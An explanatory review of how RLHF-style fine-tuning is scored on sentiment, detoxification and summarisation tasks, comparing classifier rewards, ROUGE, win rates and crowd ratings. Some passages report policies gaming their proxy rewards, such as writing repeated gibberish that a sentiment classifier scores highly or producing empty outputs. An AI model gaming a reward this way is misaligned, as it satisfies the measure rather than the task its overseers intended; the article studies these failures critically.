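# Automatic metrics and human ratings in RLHF-style fine-tuning for sentiment control, detoxification and summarisation

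## The three tasks and how their outputs are scored

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its output. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the full version of RLHF, paid labellers compare outputs, a second network learns to predict their choices, and an optimiser adjusts the language model until its outputs score well on that second network. Since 2019, researchers have repeatedly tested changes to the method on three small tasks: writing text with a positive sentiment, continuing text without turning toxic, and summarising.

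Automatic scores exist for all three tasks and cost almost nothing to compute. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, and many papers contain none. "RLHF-style" therefore also covers studies that keep the optimisation but replace human feedback with a classifier. Whether a better score means better text depends on what the score counts, which is less obvious than its name suggests.

### The tasks

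In the sentiment task, the model must continue the opening of a passage in a positive tone. Given "The film opens in a fishing village, and for the first half hour", the continuation "I could not look away" succeeds and "I kept checking my watch" fails. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used excerpts of 32 to 64 tokens from a corpus of books and had the model add 24 more. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used the openings of IMDb film reviews, and later papers have often reused that version.

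Detoxification works the same way with a different goal. The prompts usually come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), a dataset built from web pages linked on Reddit. Gehman and colleagues drew 25,000 sentences from each of four bands of toxicity, from harmless to very toxic, and cut every sentence in half. The model is given the first half, about 12 tokens on average, and writes up to 20 more tokens. For example, it could continue "When the driver finally climbed out of the van, he was full of" harmlessly with "apologies" or toxically with a string of abuse. Gehman and colleagues found that innocent-looking prompts ending in an opening quotation mark or in a phrase such as "full of" were among those that led every model they tried to produce toxic text.

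Summarisation has two standard datasets. One, TL;DR (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), contains about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a summary by its writer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, cut it to 123,169 posts, keeping only summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length on comparisons. In one of their examples, a nervous 20-year-old asks for advice before a first date at the beach. His own summary mentions the date, the beach and his terror. Their trained model's summary adds that the pair will cycle there. Neither summary mentions that the two met at a festival, and it is not obvious that either should.

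CNN/Daily Mail is a collection of news articles with reference summaries. A good summary of a story about a council vote on a bridge would give the decision, the cost and the main objection in two or three sentences. News writers put the important facts first, so lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences, is hard to beat. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers preferred lead-3 to the dataset's reference summaries. The team trained on Reddit posts instead, mainly because such simple copying worked so well on the news articles.

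### How the training works

A study usually begins by fine-tuning a pretrained model on ordinary examples of the task, such as film reviews or human-written summaries. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference model. Another copy, the policy, is the one that training changes. (The word comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action. Here the action is the next token.) Training then repeats a short cycle:

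1. The policy writes an output for each prompt in a batch.
2. A scoring network gives each output a number, the reward.
3. The training code subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model.
4. An optimisation algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that outputs with a high net reward become more likely.

One of the two kinds of scoring network is a reward model, which learns from human comparisons. Under the usual assumption, the probability that a labeller picks output A over output B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 1 in A's favour corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller picks A, and a difference of 2 to 88%. Because the probability depends only on the difference, the raw score of a single output has no meaning on its own. Stiennon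 and colleagues shifted their scale so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

The alternative is a classifier reward, which comes directly from an existing sentiment or toxicity classifier. Many sentiment and detoxification studies use one, and no human labeller compares the policy's outputs during training. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes its detoxification experiment as "RLHF-style", although a pretrained classifier supplies every reward. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar experiment as RLHF. People did label the data used to train such classifiers, but they labelled other texts, often for another purpose, before the policy existed.

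The penalty has the same form in either case. For a prompt x and an output y, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the reference model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become 150 times as likely as the reference model to write a certain sentence. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so that sentence loses 0.5 of its reward. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure in units called nats of how far the policy's distribution has moved.

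Ziegler and colleagues explain that without this penalty, optimising a sentiment classifier would lead to incoherent text. The penalty also keeps the policy's outputs close to the text on which the reward model's predictions are valid. It was part of how their sentiment task was defined, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

Any method can obtain more reward by drifting further, so reward alone is a poor measure of a method's quality. Researchers therefore plot the reward-KL frontier, the highest average reward a method reaches at each KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues sum the divergence over all the tokens of an output, and Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats in one experiment with 24-token continuations. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) uses KL per token in its IMDb plots, with values around 0.03. Readers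 can't compare these figures without knowing how long the outputs were.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, pursues the same objective with neither a separate reward model nor a PPO loop. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty is

π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)] + β · log Z(x). The constant is very expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible output. But a comparison always involves two outputs for the same prompt, and in the difference between their rewards the constant cancels. DPO puts the remaining log ratios into the formula for a labeller's choice and adjusts the policy until the recorded choices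 become as probable as possible. It needs only a fixed set of ranked pairs, and nothing in the procedure requires that a person did the ranking. For the IMDb task a sentiment classifier did it.

### Scores for continuations

Sentiment and toxicity are scored with classifiers that assign each text a probability between 0 and 1. For toxicity, the long-standing source is Perspective API, an online classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its developers define a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. They calibrated the scores so that 0.7 should mean a 70% chance that readers find the text toxic. Because the score doesn't measure severity, a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat.

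Ziegler and colleagues used the sentiment classifier's log odds, log[p/(1 − p)], as the reward instead of the probability p. The choice matters when p is near 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log odds, so a policy trained on log odds can keep gaining reward long after any reader would have called the text positive.

A language model's output varies between samples, so a detoxification study has to summarise many continuations per prompt. Gehman and colleagues used 25 continuations and two statistics. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scores 0.5 or more. If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.05 and one scores 0.70, their mean toxicity is below 0.08, but the prompt contributes 0.70 to the expected maximum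 and counts towards the toxicity probability.

Both statistics describe the worst continuation in a batch, and they are easy to misread. GPT-2 (an early OpenAI model) had a toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts, which does not mean half its continuations were toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure, since 1 − 0.974²⁵ is about 0.48.

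The number of draws matters for the same reason. Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt from PPLM, which steers GPT-2 with a classifier's gradients during generation, because it was so slow. PPLM had the lowest expected maximum in their comparison, 0.32 on non-toxic prompts, but part of that lead may reflect the smaller sample, since a maximum over 10 draws tends to be lower than a maximum over 25.

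*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) keeps the 25 continuations and both formulas but takes the scores from Detoxify, another toxicity classifier. The statistics have the same names, but a score of 0.5 on one classifier may not correspond to 0.5 on the other.

A policy could avoid toxicity by writing gibberish, so studies usually add a check on fluency. The standard one is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token under some scoring model. If that model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Lower values mean more predictable text. The scoring model is often bigger than the one under test. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), for instance, Llama 3.1-70B scores text from Llama 3.1-8B. For two older methods in that paper's comparison, increasing a strength setting lowers toxicity but raises perplexity,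 so a toxicity score alone is weak evidence of how well a method works.

Text that repeats one phrase over and over is highly predictable but not good, and distinct-n is meant to detect this repetition. It is the number of different n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) divided by the total number of n-grams. In "the film was great the film was great", four of the eight words are different, so distinct-1 is 0.5, and four of the seven adjacent pairs are different, so distinct-2 is 0.57. Some studies compute the ratio within one text and others across all continuations of a prompt. The ratio falls as texts get longer, because common words recur, and random words would score very well on it.

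### Scores for summaries

ROUGE is an automatic metric that scores a summary by counting the words it shares with a human-written reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the result by the number of words in the reference (or word pairs, for ROUGE-2) gives recall, and dividing it by the number in the output gives precision. Papers mostly report F1, the harmonic mean of the two.

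Suppose the reference summary is "my roommate stopped paying rent and I am moving out". One system produces the faithful paraphrase "I will leave because my flatmate no longer pays rent". Another swaps the two people and produces "I stopped paying rent and my roommate is moving out". All three sentences have ten words, so precision, recall and F1 are equal for each output.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
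|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 3/10 = 0.30 | 0/9 = 0.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 |
| False sentence | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 6/10 = 0.60 |

The paraphrase shares only "I", "my" and "rent" with the reference, while the false sentence shares everything except "am". Many implementations reduce words to their stems first, which would match "pays" with "paying" and raise the paraphrase's ROUGE-1 score to 0.40, still less than half the false sentence's score. ROUGE doesn't use the original post or measure whether a summary correctly states who did what to whom.

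In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026), training GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, for factual consistency raised its TL;DR score on AlignScore, an automatic consistency measure, from 89.6 to 93.8, while its ROUGE-L score fell from 26.8 to 22.3. This result shows that a drop in ROUGE is weak evidence that summaries got worse. It doesn't prove that they got better, because AlignScore is also automatic and a method built to improve consistency metrics should do well on one.

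The win rate is based on a judge's choices instead of word counts. It is the share of paired comparisons in which the judge picks one system's output over another's, so 50% means parity. Interpreting a win rate requires knowing both the opponent and the judge. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to compare each model's summaries with the reference summaries, and their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only on examples. Rafailov and colleagues used the same opponent but had GPT-4 do most of the judging, and language-model judges need to be checked against people. A win rate also doesn't measure the margin, so a system that is slightly better every time scores 100%.

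Ratings fill some of that gap. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers grade summaries from 1 to 7 on four separate axes:

- **Coverage:** how much of the important information in the post the summary contains.
- **Accuracy:** how far the post supports the statements in the summary.
- **Coherence:** how easy the summary is to read on its own.
- **Overall quality:** a single grade for the summary as a whole.

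The false sentence about the rent would score badly on accuracy but well on coherence, and neither ROUGE nor a win rate can capture that difference. Ratings also show how often a system's output is very good, whereas a win rate shows only how it compares with something else. Summaries from the team's larger policy, which has 6.7 billion parameters, received the top score of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human-written references.

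### Training signal, test measure, definition of success

The same score can play three different roles in a study. It can be the training signal, which the optimiser increases. It can be the test measure, which researchers compute on the finished policy's outputs and report in the results. It can also be the definition of success, the standard by which an output counts as good. Much confusion about these tasks comes from papers in which one score has more than one role, or in which nobody measured what the researchers cared about.

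Rafailov and colleagues use a single sentiment classifier throughout their IMDb experiment. Its probabilities determine which continuation in each training pair counts as preferred, and its average output is the reward on the frontier plot. The paper treats the classifier as the ground truth, so the measure and the goal are identical by definition. This is a sound design for comparing optimisers, but it cannot measure, and was never meant to measure, whether a reader would find the reviews positive.

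Detoxification experiments tend to use different classifiers for training and testing, but not to check the results against human judgement. Hu and colleagues reward their policy with a hate-speech classifier called LFTW R4 Target and test it with an independent one, da-electra-hatespeech-detection. Using a separate classifier is good practice because it can expose a policy that has merely learned the quirks of the training classifier. This one is an odd choice, however, because its developers built it for Danish (the "da" in its name) and the prompts are in English. Hu and colleagues found that their gains also held under three other toxicity classifiers, which is somewhat reassuring, but they do not address what readers would find toxic.

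Stiennon and colleagues most fully separated the training signal, the test measure and the definition of success. They trained against a reward model and tested mainly with labellers' preferences, but defined success by their own judgement of how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who has not read it. Because they had written this definition down, they could check the labellers against it, and the labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons. Human ratings need this kind of check as much as classifiers do. Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a policy with the same pool of people whose choices had trained it, because high ratings might show only that the policy had learned those people's habits.

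### Why these tasks have lasted

Researchers use a classifier instead of human labellers for the sentiment task mostly because of cost. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) starts from the observation that a human preference label often costs far more than generating another output, and it tests its rule for choosing which pairs to label partly on IMDb. A classifier makes the comparisons free, so a researcher can train the same method many times. The frontier plot of Rafailov and colleagues took 22 training runs, each tested after every 100 steps, and paying people to grade all those outputs would be too expensive.

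A computable reward also lets researchers measure how much a policy could still improve, which they can't do with human preferences. When the reward is a known function, the best possible policy at each KL divergence is also known in principle. Ziegler and colleagues estimated it by sampling and plotted it beside PPO's results. These experiments can also use small models. Ziegler and colleagues used one with 124 million parameters, and many of the 2026 experiments use models with under 3 billion, far smaller than the systems people now use every day.

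Researchers also reuse set-ups out of habit, which helps comparison. Hu and colleagues took their detoxification set-up from a public recipe that Hugging Face published in 2023, by way of a 2025 paper on filtering training data. On TL;DR, *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports GPT-4 win rates against the reference summaries of 57.3% for PPO and 61.2% for DPO, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Rafailov and colleagues had reported about 57% and 61% three years earlier with GPT-J. The match is partly luck, since the models differ, but it shows how a new method (here with 68.1%) can be placed in an existing ranking. The TL;DR experiment in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps the batch size, learning rate and sampling temperature of the 2023 DPO paper but replaces GPT-4 with GPT-5-mini as the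 judge.

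## Sentiment experiments in which a classifier defines success

When researchers define a sentiment classifier as the true reward, they can calculate what an ideal policy would achieve and measure how far an algorithm falls short of it. This measurement does not show whether readers agree with the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues are unusual in that they also asked people.

### The best possible policy

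As in the derivation of DPO, the ideal policy π* gives each continuation a probability proportional to

ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

To prove this, Rafailov and colleagues rewrite the training objective. For each prompt it equals

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*),

where Z(x) is the constant from that derivation. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other policy can do better.

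Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are positive and β is 0.5. A positive continuation earns a reward of 1, and any other earns 0. Before rescaling, the probability of each positive continuation is then multiplied by e², about 7.39, and that of every other continuation by 1. The positive share becomes 7.39/8.39, or 88%. The divergence from the reference model is 0.88 · ln(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 · ln(0.12/0.5), about 0.33 nats.

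After the penalty, this policy scores 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.72. The reference model scores 0.50 and an entirely positive policy 0.65, because removing the last negative continuations costs more in penalty than it earns in reward. A smaller β makes it worthwhile to go further:

| β | Positive share | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.60 |
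| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 0.69 |

The last row is close to the smallest KL divergence from the reference model at which every continuation is positive. Half of the reference model's continuations are positive, so a policy reaches this minimum by dropping the negative ones and doubling the probability of the rest, which gives a divergence of ln 2, about 0.69 nats. In general, keeping only a fraction f of the reference model's output gives a divergence of ln(1/f). If one continuation in 20 were positive, the minimum for a fully positive policy would be 3.0 nats.

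The ideal policy also keeps the positive continuations in their original proportions. A policy that answers every prompt with the same cheerful sentence earns the same reward of 1, but if the reference model writes that sentence one time in a million, the divergence is 13.8 nats. A reward-KL plot therefore places the two policies far apart despite their equal rewards.

### What more divergence buys

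Real experiments often allow much more than 0.69 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 in their sentiment experiment with human labellers, and Rafailov and colleagues set targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 for PPO. Ten nats is enough to keep only the top 1 in 22,000 of the reference model's continuations. In the worked case, going beyond ln 2 nats would not increase the reward. With a continuous reward it could, because such a reward also ranks the positive continuations against each other.

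Two continuations can be equally likely under the reference model but have positive probabilities of 0.9 and 0.999 under the classifier. With β still at 0.5, the ideal policy generates the second 1.2 times as often as the first if the reward is the probability, and about 12,000 times as often if the reward is the log odds. Most readers would probably call both continuations positive. The extra divergence produces text to which the classifier assigns a higher positive probability, but which need not be happier or better written.

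Ziegler and colleagues also removed the penalty. Their policy reached average log odds of about 8, equivalent to a 99.97% probability of being positive. For every prompt they print, it wrote the same gibberish, including the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Adding a bonus for varied output produced different gibberish with about the same score. The classifier had learned to separate good reviews from bad ones, but its training did not require it to recognise text that was not a review.

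### A simulated labeller

The classifier in that experiment was a small network that Ziegler and colleagues had trained on Amazon product reviews. They used it mainly to simulate a human labeller who always picks the continuation with the higher score. They wanted to know how many such choices a reward model needs before fine-tuning with it works as well as fine-tuning with the classifier directly.

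With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated queries, a 124-million-parameter policy held to 8 nats of KL divergence achieved a true score close to that of a policy trained on the classifier itself. Early in training, using the learned reward model sometimes sped up learning.

To estimate the ideal policy's score, they sampled many continuations from the reference model and reweighted each by exp(r/β). After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO was still well short of this optimum. Longer training closed most of the gap. A policy's position on such a plot therefore depends on how long it was trained as well as on the algorithm.

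The estimate works only at modest divergences. At 10 nats the ideal policy concentrates on continuations so rare that a sample of thousands from the reference model may contain none of them. PPO's scores kept rising at these higher divergences, but the researchers could not draw enough samples to estimate how much better an ideal policy would have done.

### What human labellers preferred

Ziegler and colleagues then compared the classifier-trained policy with one trained on human choices. Labellers read a book excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices and used it to train a 774-million-parameter policy. Three labellers then compared the two policies' continuations of each of 1,024 new excerpts, and the majority preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77% of the excerpts.

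This is the most informative result in the group, because it tests the classifier's definition of success against human judgement. The human-trained policy also beat the starting model, in 88% of contexts. If the usual logistic formula for choices holds across all three models, the two win rates imply that the classifier-trained policy would beat the starting model about 69% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the paper reports no direct comparison, but it suggests that training on the classifier moved the text in the right direction, though not as far as people wanted.

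One likely reason is that a favourable review differs from a happy story. The labellers' instructions told them to consider the moods of the characters and the narrator, and the mood implied by events. Amazon reviews rarely have characters. In the paper's sample outputs, the classifier-trained policy sometimes continues a novel in the voice of a reviewer. One excerpt about a local politician continues with "I love that story. You should read it again." In another, a character in a fantasy tale says "I love this whole room." Someone smiles, or has a great smile, in seven of the human-trained policy's nine printed continuations, compared with two of nine for the classifier-trained policy.

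The labellers were also told to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful, a rule the classifier did not have. A programming error showed how well a reward model could learn this rule. The error reversed the sign of the reward but still kept the text fluent, and the policy soon wrote only sexually explicit continuations, even for innocent prompts.

The reward network trained on human choices also started from the 774-million-parameter language model, while the Amazon classifier had only six layers. The 77% may therefore partly reflect a better network rather than better labels. Separating the two causes would require a classifier of similar size trained on fiction, which the study did not include.

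Ziegler and colleagues themselves raised a more serious objection, which is that the judges came from the same pool of labellers whose choices had trained the winning policy. These labellers may, for example, share a liking for smiling characters that helped it win. This makes 77% a poor estimate of what other readers would prefer. The objection is weaker as a defence of the classifier, because the task was to write what these labellers, who often disagreed among themselves, would call positive and happy. A policy optimised for the classifier did that noticeably worse than one trained on a few thousand of their choices.

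More human data hardly helped. The policy trained on 5,000 choices won 48% of contexts against one trained on 20,000, and 50% against one whose labellers kept judging new outputs during training. Human preferences took fewer choices to learn than a simple classifier, but the two experiments used policies of different sizes and measured success differently. The simulated experiment measured how close a policy came to the highest possible log odds, whereas the human one recorded only which continuation people preferred, so a policy could do well in it without being close to optimal.

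The team repeated the experiment with "vividly descriptive" as the goal, asking labellers to count only physical details. With 5,000 choices and a target of 6 nats, the trained policy beat the starting model in 86% of contexts. A few thousand choices were therefore enough for a second simple stylistic goal, though the experiment had no classifier-trained policy for comparison.

### The IMDb frontier

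Rafailov and colleagues moved the task to film reviews, which suit a sentiment classifier better than novels do because reviewers usually state an opinion. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews and used it to write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long. The sentiment classifier SiEBERT ranked the four continuations of each opening, giving six preference pairs per opening, or 150,000 in all.

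DPO trained on these pairs directly. PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs, while a variant, PPO-GT, used the classifier's own scores. Across 22 runs, DPO reached the highest reward at every KL divergence. Errors in a learned reward model can't explain its lead over PPO-GT, which had the exact reward but optimised it less efficiently. This fits the earlier finding that PPO can stop well short of the optimum. Unlike the plot by Ziegler and colleagues, the plot of these results has no curve for the ideal policy, so it doesn't show how close DPO came to the optimum.

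The paper treats the classifier as the ground truth, but according to its appendix, the team chose larger models because the default ones wrote low-quality text and gave "somewhat inaccurate" rewards. The researchers presumably judged the rewards inaccurate by comparing them with their own reading of the reviews. Human judgement therefore helped to select the classifier but had no part in measuring the results.

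### Later versions of the experiment

Many papers have since reused the frontier to compare small changes in training. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) argued that DPO wastes information by treating a narrow preference and a strong one alike. Their method, ODPO, requires a bigger gap in the policy's probabilities when the classifier's scores are further apart. They ran each method 28 times per dataset and identified the runs that no other run beat on both reward and KL. ODPO accounted for 100% of these with 5,000 training pairs, 66% with 7,500 and 100% with 10,000.

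That statistic counts the winning runs but doesn't measure their lead, so a method could score 100% by winning every run narrowly. A footnote reports that using 10,000 pairs instead of 7,500 brought the average probability of positive sentiment closer to 1 but made the KL divergence about ten times as large, which a plot of reward alone would not have shown.

Han and colleagues used the frontier to test their rule for choosing which pairs to label. In one test they had 1,000 prompts with two continuations each and could label only 175 pairs. In another they had 175 prompts with eight continuations each and could label one pair per prompt. In both tests, the rule gave a better frontier than choosing pairs arbitrarily. They call the classifier a "proxy reward", a more cautious term than "ground truth", but the procedure is the same.

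Other studies changed how the simulated labeller chooses. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) converts SiEBERT's output to log odds and applies the logistic formula, so the labeller sometimes prefers the continuation with the lower score. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) rescales a classifier's probability to run from −1 to 1 and adds random noise from a distribution that gives the same formula. It also gives the labeller an outside option with a score of 0, so the labeller can reject both continuations.

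The choice of scale has a large effect on how often a labeller prefers one continuation to another. If a classifier gives two continuations probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9 of being positive, a labeller based on log odds picks the first 92% of the time. One based on the rescaled probability, with noise of standard size and no outside option, picks it 54% of the time. Neither figure comes from observing people.

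*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) uses formulas to simulate the preferences of whole groups of people. The majority wants short reviews, while the minority's score is 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. When the minority supplied 1% of the data, the new method raised the minority's average score from 0.590 to 0.687, compared with 0.808 for a policy trained on the true formulas. Because the researchers know exactly what each simulated group wants, they can test whether an algorithm neglects a small group, but not whether real groups differ in this way.

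*dFlowGRPO* (2026) adds a term to the reward to discourage repetition. The policy completes a review with 32 tokens, and its reward is the probability of the target sentiment plus distinct-1, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Training raised the success rate from 60% to 99% and the average reward from 1.52 to 1.99, out of a possible 2. Since the sentiment term can't exceed 1, distinct-1 must have averaged at least 0.98, so the texts repeated almost no words. Ordinary English of that length usually repeats "the", "a" or "and". The extra term prevents repetitive text but may have pushed the policy towards unnatural wording.

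*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* addresses a more basic failure, in which the policy writes nothing. SiEBERT returns a score even for an empty string, and the paper's averages over all 2,048 test prompts include empty outputs. The paper records a KL divergence of zero for an output with no tokens, so writing nothing appears on the plot to add no divergence. To expose this problem, the paper also reports the share of non-empty outputs and their average length.

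These changes make it hard to compare rewards between papers. The table gives each study's reward for a continuation that its classifier rates 90% likely to be positive, when positive is the target sentiment.

| Study | Reward at a probability of 0.9 | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | 0.9 | 0 to 1 |
| Amini and colleagues (in training) | 1.9 | 0 to 2, with a jump at the boundary between negative and positive |
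| *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* | 0.8 | −1 to 1 |
| *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* | 2.2 | unlimited |
| *dFlowGRPO* | 0.9 plus distinct-1 | 0 to 2 |

### How far a frontier vouches for the text

A frontier shows the classifier score an algorithm achieves at each level of divergence from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues recruited volunteers to compare summaries but used only the classifier to judge film reviews, so their plot can't show whether people would find the reviews positive, natural or on topic.

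The KL axis covers the last two only at small divergences, where the policy must write much like the reference model. If 5% of the reference model's continuations are off topic, a policy at 0.33 nats could, in the worst case, raise that share to about 30%, and one at 2 nats to about 82%. From 3.0 nats upwards, every continuation could be off topic.

Training does not push the model towards this worst case unless off-topic text scores well. But it does little to prevent it when the classifier reads only the new words, as in *dFlowGRPO*, and not the opening they are meant to continue. The PPO runs on the original IMDb plot had KL targets of 3 to 12 nats, and a KL in that range does not by itself guarantee that a review stays on topic.

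## Models scored by both classifiers and crowds

Three studies from 2021 and 2022 report both classifier scores and crowd ratings for the same systems, which the IMDb frontier papers do not. The raters largely agreed with the classifier's ranking on sentiment. However, they saw no difference in toxicity between two systems whose classifier scores differed by a factor of ten, probably because toxic text was too rare to appear often in the pairs they read.

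### The systems and the rating questions

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered GPT-2 Large without reinforcement learning. Their method leaves the model's weights alone and changes its word choices during generation. It uses two further models. An "expert" has learned from about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" from about 160,000 that at least half of the annotators did. At each step, the method multiplies GPT-2's probability for a token by

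(P⁺/P⁻)^α,

where P⁺ and P⁻ are the probabilities that the expert and the anti-expert give the token, and then rescales. With α at 2, the value in the main experiment, a word that the anti-expert finds four times as likely as the expert does loses fifteen sixteenths of its weight.

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning in *Quark*. Quark samples continuations from the policy, scores them with a classifier and sorts them into five equal groups by reward. It then trains the policy to generate each group's text after a token that marks the group, with a KL penalty to limit drift. At test time, the policy receives the token for the best group. Lu and colleagues also trained a PPO baseline.

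Most of the other systems in the two papers are older methods that don't use reinforcement learning. DAPT continues GPT-2's pretraining on the 2% of web documents that Perspective API scores as least toxic. GeDi reweights GPT-2's tokens with a smaller model that can write in both the wanted and unwanted styles. PPLM steers GPT-2 with a classifier's gradients. CTRL, which appears only in the sentiment tests, is a language model trained to follow style codes.

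Liu and colleagues compared DExperts with four other systems on 120 non-toxic prompts, using two pairs of continuations for each prompt and system. Three crowd workers judged each of the 960 pairs, choosing which text was less toxic, more fluent and more topical, or calling the two equal. Lu and colleagues asked the same questions about 1,200 pairs, comparing their system with six others on 100 prompts. For toxicity, they asked which text was "less rude, disrespectful or unreasonable", which closely follows Perspective's definition.

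In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022) compared supervised fine-tuning, PPO and NLPO as ways to train a small GPT-2 to continue IMDb reviews in a positive tone. NLPO, their variant of PPO, restricts the policy to tokens to which a recent copy of the policy assigns high probability. Three people rated each text on a scale, rather than comparing pairs, for how well it did the task in context and how well written it was.

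### Why raters missed a tenfold difference in toxicity

The table combines the automatic and human toxicity results for Quark on RealToxicityPrompts. The implied rate is a calculation explained below.

| System | Toxicity probability | Implied rate per continuation | Raters found Quark less toxic | Raters found the other system less toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.520 | 2.9% | 21% | 7% |
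| PPLM | 0.518 | 2.9% | 20% | 8% |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 1.8% | 12% | 12% |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 1.0% | 15% | 6% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 0.5% | 14% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.044 | 0.18% | 12% | 12% |
| Quark | 0.035 | 0.14% | | |

In the remaining 72% to 79% of comparisons, raters favoured neither text. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark less toxic than every baseline, but on these prompts it tied with DAPT and PPO. The tie with PPO is unsurprising because its scores are close to Quark's, but DAPT's toxicity probability is ten times Quark's.

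The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations reaches the 0.5 threshold, so it is far higher than the risk for a single continuation. If every continuation carried the same risk, as in the earlier estimate for GPT-2, that risk would be 1.8% for DAPT and 0.14% for Quark. Nearly all the text from both systems is non-toxic by Perspective's standard, but sampling 25 continuations per prompt turns a difference of 1.6 percentage points per continuation into one of 32 points per prompt.

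Raters saw only one continuation from each system at a time. If they had always preferred the non-toxic text when exactly one of the two was toxic, and otherwise called the pair equal, they would have favoured Quark over DAPT by just 1.6 percentage points. That margin is the difference between the two systems' toxicity rates, because pairs in which both texts are toxic cancel out. In 200 pairs, raters would have seen three or four toxic texts from DAPT and probably none from Quark.

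Real raters chose one text over the other in 24% of these comparisons, far more often than texts above the threshold should appear at those rates, so many of their choices must reflect milder differences or chance. With 200 pairs and one verdict per pair, the standard error of the gap is about 3.5 points, roughly twice the expected gap of 1.6 points. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take roughly 7,000 pairs. The even split is therefore only weak evidence that DAPT and Quark are equally toxic, and only weak evidence against Perspective's ranking.

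The implied rates are lower bounds on the true average because prompts differ in how often they produce toxic text. The toxicity probability counts each prompt at most once, however many of its continuations are toxic, so it understates risk concentrated on a few prompts. For example, GPT-2 would also reach 0.520 if 45% of prompts never produced toxic text and the rest did so 11% of the time. Its average rate would then be 6%, not 2.9%.

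Such concentration may help explain why raters preferred Quark to GPT-2 by 14 points, when the lower bounds predict fewer than 3. The raters may also have noticed rudeness that Perspective scored below 0.5. The gap is about four standard errors, so the crowd confirmed that Quark makes GPT-2 less toxic. Liu and colleagues found something similar for DExperts, which raters judged less toxic than GPT-2 more often than the reverse, by 10 points.

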